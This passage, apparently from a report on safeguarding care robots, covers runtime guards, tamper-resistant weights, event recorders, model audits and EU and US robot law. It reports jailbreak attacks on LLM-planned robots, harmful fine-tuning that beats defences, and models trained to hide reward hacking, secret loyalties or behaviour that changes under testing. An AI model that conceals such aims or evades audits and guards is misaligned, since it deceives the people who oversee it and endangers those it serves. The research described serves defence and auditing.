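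*Humanoid robots*, a university lecture (Hoffmann, 2024), includes power and force limiting among the methods for robots that work beside people. Limiting speed is especially effective because a moving robot's energy rises with the square of its speed. Slowing a 40 kg robot from 2 metres per second to 0.5 cuts its energy from 80 joules to 5.

Hoffmann also lists speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. Suppose a nurse walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while it moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to brake steadily to a stop. In that time she covers 0.64 metres and the robot covers 0.25, so it has to begin reacting while they are at least 0.89 metres apart.

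Force limits that shut off a robot's power work better for arms and wheeled robots than for humanoids, which may fall over. They don't prevent bad advice, spying or failure to report a missed dose of medicine. An owner may also be able to open the robot and bypass the controller that enforces the limit. But an inspector can test a force limit by measuring how hard the robot pushes, without reading its code.

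### Runtime guards

A runtime guard checks a robot's planned actions before the robot carries them out, so it can block harmful plans that involve no excessive speed or force, such as parking in front of an emergency exit. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built one, RoboGuard, for robots that plan with a language model (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025).

A designer gives RoboGuard general rules in ordinary language, such as not to harm anyone, and a description of what the robot can do. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places, objects and people. A separate language model, which never receives the user's requests, uses this map to turn the general rules into specific ones. For example, if a person is standing in one part of a room, the model can write a rule that forbids the robot to drive there.

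The model writes these specific rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never enter region 3". An ordinary program then checks each step of the proposed plan against the rules. The robot follows the plan if it obeys them; otherwise, the program substitutes a plan that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested the guard with seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including hitting a person and secretly watching someone. They worded each request in ten ways and tried it in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per attack. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wording that gets past a planner's refusals.

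| Attack in simulation | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a template designed to bypass refusals | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, aimed at the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted to the guard's inputs and outputs | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the map and the guard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

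The guard did not block any of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when the guard was off and with none when it was on. This is encouraging, but 35 trials cannot rule out a small failure rate. A guard with a true failure rate of 5.2% would still have about a 15% chance of stopping all 35 requests, if the trials were independent. An attacker can also keep trying, and at a 2.3% chance of success per attempt, 30 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

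Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking program always enforces the specific rules it receives. The failures occurred when the language model wrote the wrong rules. In some tests, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, RoboPAIR's success rate in the simulated office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

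RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. If faulty or corrupted sensors leave a person off the map, the guard has no basis for blocking a route that would hit them. The attackers in these tests could change only their requests, even when they could see how the guard worked. An intruder with root access might delete the guard unless it ran on separate hardware. Whoever configures the guard chooses its rules, so a maker that wanted its care robot to sell subscriptions to confused residents would leave out any rule against doing so.

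### Weights that resist retraining

Developers have also tried to make a model's good behaviour hard to train away. Some simulate harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that real attempts will have less effect. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it without the developer's permission.

These defences have mostly failed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It searched for the most damaging version of each modification that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. It then rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the modifications.

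Some defences damaged the model more than they protected it. A method called TAR lowered one Llama model's worst rating by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from 0.45 to about 0.18. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, left Llama models scoring 0.07 to 0.09, about the same as random guessing, and still didn't prevent most of the harmful answers.

A defence called Booster worked better against a deliberately weak attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps. After Hossain and colleagues tuned it, Booster reduced one model's rating under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the rating under a full-strength attack was still at least 0.82.

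Researchers may have overestimated such defences because their tests were too weak. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands of steps of harmful training, while other researchers' tests found that the best defences withstood only several hundred. Companies also rarely publish such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

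Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) calls this useful but "not unbreakable". Filtering could keep specialist knowledge about weapons out of a model, but it is less suitable for a care robot, which may need to know where the kitchen knives are and when a resident is most likely to agree to a request.

The TamperBench results also show only whether a modified model will answer harmful requests, which is not the aim of most selfish reprogramming. A company may only want its robot to recommend a particular pharmacy, and ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model that preference. A defence strong enough to prevent this would probably also stop owners from adapting the robot for good reasons.

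### Event recorders

A recorder can help investigators find out what a robot did and why, but it cannot prevent reprogramming. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, which Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017. It would store the internal state of the part that governs the robot's ethics. In the shell game, this record could have shown that the robot scored outcomes highest when the player lost.

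*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for a robot's data recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The records can include motor commands, sensor readings and camera images. Recording the robot's decisions and the reasons for them is optional, so a maker could follow the standard without storing the evidence that would matter most in a case of reprogramming.

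When a recorder's memory is full, new records replace the oldest. A recorder that held a million records and added one every second would cover less than 12 days. That is long enough to investigate most collisions, but a care home might have silenced its robot's alerts months earlier. Longer recordings, however, could include months of sound and pictures from a resident's room.

The draft standard protects each record with a checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents. The checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new one. A stronger design would put a cryptographic hash of each record into the next one. An intruder who changed an old record would then have to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. If the robot regularly sent its latest hash to someone outside, that person could detect even a complete recalculation.

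In the mock accident, the exoskeleton's recorder logged 12 values once a second. All of them went to zero when the worker fell, which gave the two investigators clear evidence that the power had failed. They were less certain about an earlier scuffle, in which a colleague accused the worker of pushing him with the exoskeleton. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle sensors' readings. The exercise shows how a recorder can help investigators understand an honest accident, but it didn't test whether the log would be reliable in a cover-up, because nobody tried to falsify it.

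### Audits for hidden aims

Auditors can also look for an aim that someone has hidden in a model's weights. To test how well this works, researchers plant such aims and challenge others to find them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective.

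Sheshadri and colleagues produced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the audited model to continue. The average success rate across all the tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models.

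One of the hidden behaviours resembled loyalty to particular people. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, but treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. The agent did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

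Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty that was harder to find. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations with such users and almost never otherwise. Fixed sets of test questions exposed nothing unless the auditors already knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time.

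An auditor could test every combination of politician and condition, but this would quickly become impractical. With 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 100,000 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they checked the training data. They mixed the harmful examples with ordinary conversations, took random samples of 100 and had a language model rate each example for signs of trouble. When one example in eight was harmful, a sample would have contained about twelve harmful examples, and five of the seven rated highest were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, a sample would have contained about three, and one of the three rated highest was harmful. Checking only the highest-rated examples would therefore miss many harmful ones, but finding one could be enough to start an investigation. Someone could still disguise the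 data, as the experiment with harmless-looking number sequences suggests.

Audits can also produce false accusations. When Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 conversations before it was trained to be loyal. An auditor therefore needs to compare a suspect model with a similar one that has no planted loyalty.

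### Safeguards against each party

| Safeguard | Maker | Owner | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted rules and a server check | Does not stop it, because it controls the keys | May prevent editing, but the owner can disconnect the robot | Keeps out those without keys; making the check fail may be enough |
| Signed software | Does not stop it, because it signs the software | Prevents changes to files that the signature covers | Blocks unsigned updates, but not attacks on running programs |
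| Separate speed and force limits | The maker sets them, but outsiders can measure them | Works if the owner cannot easily bypass the hardware | Prevents excessive force, but not spying or bad advice |
| Runtime guard | Does not stop it, because it can choose the rules | Depends on who can edit the rules | Blocks most harmful requests; root access may defeat it |
| Weights that resist retraining | Does not stop it, because it trains the model | Little protection against a determined owner | Little protection once the intruder has the weights |
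| Event recorder | Can reveal abuse if the maker does not control the records | Can reveal abuse if the owner cannot erase them | Can help investigators reconstruct an attack |
| Audit of the model and its training data | Sometimes reveals a hidden aim | Sometimes reveals harmful fine-tuning | Sometimes reveals altered weights or data |

### The maker holds the keys

None of these safeguards restricts the maker, who could remove any of them without anyone else's agreement. A lock that needed a key the maker doesn't have would be an exception.

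A care robot could be fitted with a chip that accepts an update only if both the maker and an independent inspector have signed it. This would stop the maker from secretly updating the robot after it had passed an inspection. But the maker also builds the robot and could leave another way in or install a different chip, so somebody would have to examine the hardware as well. Waiting for the inspector's signature could also delay an urgent security fix.

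Inspection therefore has to come from outside the company. Inspectors can sometimes work without the maker's help, as engineers did when they measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road. Their tests need to be hard to predict, because software can behave well whenever it detects an official test. To find a hidden loyalty, they may also need the training data, which usually only the maker has.

An inspector who approves a version of the software can publish its hash, so owners can compare it with the hash of the software in their robots. But unapproved software could report the approved hash instead of its own, so the reported hash has to come from separate hardware that the inspector has good reason to trust.

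### Locks that keep out repairers

Locks against intruders can also keep out people with good reasons to open a robot. Mayoral-Vilches had to copy the G1's software to find its flaws, and the researcher who exposed the Shark flaw copied a certificate from a vacuum he owned. In the Newag dispute, an independent workshop could not return trains to service until researchers had examined the trains' software. Stronger locks might have prevented all this work without removing the problems it exposed. If a maker goes out of business or stops answering, locks may also prevent an owner from installing a repair that someone else has written.

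A switch inside the robot's case comes close to stopping intruders without locking out the owner. When someone pressed it, the robot could erase its private data, display a permanent warning, and then let the owner install software signed with her own key. Someone attacking over the internet could not press the switch, but a visitor might be able to. The switch would also let an abusive relative who owned the robot install software to spy on the person the robot was supposed to help.

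Designers can reduce the conflict by locking different parts separately. A resident's robot could let its owner change its voice or cleaning schedule while protecting its speed limit and the rule that it must report missed insulin. A repairer could read fault records and replace a motor without permission to alter that rule. Researchers could examine the code on their own robots without gaining access to anyone else's, although they might find flaws that could be exploited on other people's robots too.

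Even the insulin rule will sometimes need to change, for example when a doctor prescribes a different dose. If only the maker can unlock it, the patient has to trust a company that might misuse that access. If the care home can unlock it, she has to trust people who might silence the alert to save staff time. Requiring her doctor's approval as well would protect her from either of them acting alone, but it might delay the change.

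## Laws and standards

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded in 2016 that preventing the misuse of robots is "beyond the scope of engineering" and requires legislation. Laws on weapons and product liability already applied to robots, and several groups had proposed principles for robotics, but none had produced a binding code of conduct. Many more binding rules exist now, but most of them protect people against intruders and do much less about a maker that changes a machine for its own benefit.

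Three European Union laws matter most. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers the security of connected products, and the AI Act (2024) covers AI systems. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed parts of the AI Act and changed how it applies to machines. In the same month, the United States stopped authorising most new foreign-made mobile robots for sale.

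| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | Companies that sell AI systems and organisations that use them | Since 2 February 2025 |
| US listing of foreign-made robots | Anyone who wants to sell a new model | Since 28 July 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Mainly makers, with some duties for importers and distributors | From 20 January 2027 |
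| Cyber Resilience Act, other main duties | Makers, importers and distributors | From 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly makers; users have some duties | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Protection against tampering

The Machinery Regulation requires makers to identify the software and data that a machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and to protect both against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it contains. It must also collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, legitimate or not. If a care home changed its robot's settings, an inspector could use this evidence to detect the change but not the reason for it.

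Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a danger. They must also stop operators from changing settings or rules in dangerous ways, and a lost network connection must not create a danger. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2018 server check would probably violate the last requirement if the robot's ethical rules protected people from injury, because the robot would stop following those rules whenever the Wi-Fi failed.

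Makers must also make it possible to keep a log of interventions and each version of the safety software for five years after an upload. Machines whose behaviour can evolve through machine learning must keep data about their safety-related decisions for one year. National authorities can request these records, but only to check that the machine complies. The regulation gives a resident's family no right to see them.

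These rules would do little to stop a maker that programs its machines to serve its own interests. A maker is not a third party to its own machine, so the rule about malicious attempts does not cover what the maker does. The rule against corruption is broader, but the maker carries out the risk assessment and decides which software the machine's safety depends on. Checks by an outside body are required only for certain kinds of machine, including those in which self-evolving software performs a safety function.

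The regulation also defines a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health. A robot that recommended its maker's pharmacy would not normally meet this definition. A robot that stopped reporting a patient's missed insulin could damage her health, but the regulation mostly concerns people in or near a machine's danger zone, so it is debatable whether it covers her.

Owners have few duties. A business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the maker's obligations, but a change counts only if it creates or increases a danger in a way that requires new guards, new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. A care home that set its robot to log missed doses instead of alerting staff would need none of these, so it would not take on the maker's obligations.

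The regulation does not cover many of the machines that people have misused or broken into. It excludes cars, trains, machines specially designed for military or police use, and many household appliances, so it would not have applied to Volkswagen's cars or Newag's trains and probably does not apply to robot vacuums. Since August 2025, vacuums with Wi-Fi have had to meet cybersecurity requirements in the EU's rules on radio equipment. The regulation does cover factory arms such as those made by Universal Robots.

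### Twenty-four hours to report an attack

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given makers 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning after learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Makers file these reports through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national response team passes them to other countries where the product is on sale, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Makers must also tell affected users, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes.

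The duty covers robots that were already on the market. It continues after the maker stops supporting them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that the duty also extends to a cloud service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as remote control. The faulty permissions that exposed Shark vacuums were in such a service.

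However, makers would not have to report most of the flaws that researchers have found in robots on sale. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the duty applies only when the maker has reliable evidence that someone exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. No evidence emerged that anyone had used the Shark flaw against a stranger's vacuum, so even if the duty had already applied, SharkNinja could have missed its promised date for a fix without having to report the flaw to the authorities. An attack like the one on Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 would much more clearly require a report if the intruders had used a flaw in the product.

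Makers must also report severe incidents, such as an intruder taking over the channel they use to send security updates. An early warning could be especially valuable in that case.

The Act's broader duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to design products to be secure, keep a risk assessment up to date, and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A maker that stopped replying to researchers, as Unitree did in 2025, could then be breaking the law. But these duties will not cover products placed on the market before that date unless someone substantially modifies them, so many of the humanoids and vacuums in use today may never have to comply.

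The Act does not require owners to install updates. Universal Robots has offered a fix for its controllers since May 2026, and a factory that does not install it would not be breaking the Act, even if an intruder then took over an arm and injured a worker. The factory might still be responsible under other laws, such as those on workplace safety.

The Act's reporting duty may not cover a maker that secretly changes a customer's robot. Such a maker would be acting without the owner's permission, but the duty concerns the exploitation of a weakness, and a feature that the maker built on purpose may not count as one. If Newag did install locks in its trains, it could have argued that they were working as designed. Even if a hidden feature did count, the maker would have to report itself.

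It is also unclear whether an authority could fine a maker under the Act before December 2027 for failing to report. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that national market surveillance authorities will enforce the reporting duty. But Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application*, which reproduces the Act's timetable, lists only the article on reporting and the chapter on assessment bodies as applying early, not the article on fines.

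It is too early to know whether the reporting duty makes products safer. A rise in reports could mean either that attacks have become more common or that makers are reporting them more honestly.

### What the Omnibus changed for robots

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions tampering with training data or components, and inputs designed to mislead a model. It addresses the attacks on trained models more directly than any other European rule, since Al Nahian and colleagues planted their backdoor through altered training data and Burbano and colleagues misled models with signs. Like the Machinery Regulation, though, it is written to guard against outsiders.

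The duty was due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The stated reasons were that the technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities they needed.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that makers of robots and other machines with AI safety components could have faced duties under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. To avoid this overlap, the Omnibus removes most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in machinery, rather than only delaying them. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until those requirements take effect, makers will have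 to protect their safety software against corruption but will have no specific rules on poisoned training data.

The Commission's additions must reflect the AI Act's rules on design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list leaves out Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to follow its instructions, supervise it and keep its logs. A care home with a high-risk robot may therefore have fewer duties than under the original AI Act.

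The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or adds convenience no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The part of a care robot that recommends a pharmacy would probably not count, unlike the part that stops the robot from hitting a resident.

One of the AI Act's security duties has applied since August 2025. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the computers that hold them. This could help protect a robot whose planner relies on such a model, but it would not have stopped Al Nahian and colleagues' backdoor, which left the central model unchanged.

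### The American ban on new foreign robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorises electronic devices for sale in the United States. Equipment on its Covered List, which national security officials consider an unacceptable risk, cannot receive a new authorisation. On 28 July 2026, the FCC added foreign-made mobile robots to the list in *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

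The National Law Review sets out the definition. A robot is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is a mobile machine that can, for example, move over the ground, navigate or avoid obstacles
- it works at a distance from its operator, using commands or data from its sensors
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station
- it has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation

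The definition includes humanoids, robot dogs and, according to the FCC's published answers to questions, many robot vacuums and lawnmowers. It excludes connected cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and robotic arms fixed in place. The FCC had already listed foreign-made drones in December 2025.

"Foreign-produced" covers anything that does not qualify as a "domestic end product" under the government's Buy American rules, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). American-made components must currently account for more than 65% of a robot's value, and the threshold will rise in 2029. A robot assembled in Ohio mostly from imported parts would therefore count as foreign.

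The rule applies only to new models. Shops can go on importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised, and people can keep the robots they own (FCC, 2026). The listing does not stop federal agencies from buying or using foreign robots, though other laws may.

A separate waiver lets makers update the software, but not the hardware, of authorised robots until at least 1 January 2029. Without it, makers might have been unable to fix vulnerabilities in robots already in people's homes. However, a maker could also use these updates to reprogram the robots. If the FCC lets the waiver lapse, makers may be less able to do this, but owners could also lose security fixes.

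A company can ask for an exemption, which only the Department of War can grant. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* says applicants must disclose a great deal about their corporate structure, investors, suppliers and manufacturing. The National Law Review interprets the process as favouring companies that promise to move production to the United States, rather than as a purely technical security audit.

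### Does the place of production predict the danger?

The government gave two main reasons for the listing. One is the economic risk that the United States will come to depend on foreign suppliers for its robots. The other is that attackers or foreign governments could watch Americans through networked robots or "remotely commandeer" the machines.

The officials cited three security incidents: the exposure of thousands of household robots in early 2026, the 2025 flaw that let attackers take over Unitree robots, and an April 2025 report of a backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs. The backdoor gave remote access to the robots' cameras and full control of their movements. According to the National Law Review, it was "potentially" installed before the robots were sold. Of the three incidents, this is the closest to a maker keeping secret control of its customers' machines.

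Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the rule treats all foreign countries alike, although observers widely understand it to target China. The next table shows how the rule would apply to robots in which researchers have found serious flaws, if the maker wants to sell a new model of the same kind and has no exemption.

| Robot | Maker's home country | Would the listing block a new model? |
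|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | China | Yes |
| DJI Romo vacuum | China | Yes |
| Ecovacs Deebot vacuum | China | Yes |
| Shark vacuum | United States | Yes, unless it is made in the United States with enough American parts |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | United States | No, if it is made in the United States with enough American parts |
| Universal Robots arm | Denmark | No, because fixed arms are excluded |

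The rule could miss two of the most dangerous flaws, those in the Vision 60 and in Universal Robots' controllers. A company's nationality is also a poor guide to its security. Shark, an American company, and DJI, a Chinese one, both exposed customers' vacuums to strangers through the cloud.

A better argument for the rule than the record of flaws is that a maker can replace a robot's software the day after a government inspects it. The government's ability to punish a maker that abuses its access may matter more than inspection. American prosecutors could fine Volkswagen because it had a large business in the United States, and they would have less power over a company with no staff or property there.

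But the place of production is a poor measure of that power. A robot with $10,000 worth of parts, $6,600 of them American, could pass the 65% test if its maker assembled it in the United States, even if its main computer and the servers that update it were in China. If an American company assembled a robot in Vietnam from Vietnamese parts, the robot would fail, even though a court could easily summon the company's executives. On 22 July the FCC also banned new devices that contain certain electronic components made by companies on the Covered List. This ban only partly fixes the problem, because the robot listing identifies machines by where they are made and names no robot companies.

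A rule based on control would instead depend on who can sign a robot's updates, where those people are, and whether anyone else checks the updates. It would be harder to enforce than a rule about parts, because a company can move a signing key to another country in seconds and an inspector may not notice. It would also apply to American makers, which have the same access to their customers' robots and the same temptation to misuse it.

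The FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. Forty would be enough for most security tests, but the listing itself may make it harder for independent American researchers to buy new foreign models.

The listing can keep new models out of the country, but it does not make the robots already there safer. Its effect on security will depend on what people buy instead, which a few months of sales cannot show.

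### Voluntary standards

Technical standards are more specific than laws, but companies must follow them only if a law, regulator or contract requires it. Three standards address parts of the problem.

BS 8611, which Winfield helped to write, is a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first published in 2016 and later revised. Designers who follow it look for ethical hazards, including deception, loss of privacy and misuse, as they already look for physical ones. They would have to consider, for example, whether a care robot might mislead a resident for the benefit of its maker. The guide is therefore one of the few documents that directly address a maker's own conduct, but a maker that intended to deceive people could ignore it.

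IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one of the higher levels for users, a person can ask a robot why it has just done something. Winfield also led the group that wrote this standard. It deals with explaining a system's behaviour rather than keeping intruders out, but it could help an investigator discover that someone had changed a robot's aims, provided the robot's records and explanations were accurate.

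ISO 10218 covers the safety of industrial robots and the workplaces where companies install them. The 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements, but only where an attack could affect physical safety. They cover a factory arm that an intruder could swing at a worker, but not one that secretly sends production data to its maker. The standard was also not written for care robots.

A voluntary standard can have legal force in practice. If the European Commission recognises a standard under the Machinery Regulation, authorities presume that a machine which follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Most makers then prefer to follow the standard, because otherwise they have to show compliance another way. BS 8611 and IEEE 7001 have no comparable role in the regulation, although both deal more with a maker's motives than the standard most likely to gain legal backing.

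### Laws that can reach the maker

The most promising rules against a selfish maker come from outside cybersecurity law. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A maker that programmed a care robot to sell expensive subscriptions to residents with dementia could break this rule even if nobody hacked the robot and its software had no flaws. So could a care home that used the robot for that purpose. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

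Two things could weaken the ban. First, someone has to show significant harm, which is difficult when a robot only nudges each resident towards a slightly worse pharmacy. Second, the Omnibus exempts high-risk AI in machinery from almost all of the AI Act, including the ban in Article 5. A robot's sales talk would not normally be high-risk, but if a single model handled both conversation and safety, its maker might argue that the ban did not apply.

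Product liability law, which Vanderelst and Winfield mentioned in 2016, has also become stricter. A new EU directive, which national laws have to put into effect, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can hold a maker liable for a defect introduced by a later update. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and, if the maker refuses, presumes that the product was defective, so a maker could not protect itself just by withholding a robot's records. The directive provides compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as a resident's payment for a service she didn't need.

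Laws against deceptive selling might help a patient whose robot steers her to its maker's own pharmacy. American authorities used such laws against Volkswagen's "clean diesel" advertising and did not need a special rule about engine software. The robot's maker would be open to the same kind of claim if it had advertised impartial health advice, but the patient would have a harder case if it had promised nothing about impartiality.
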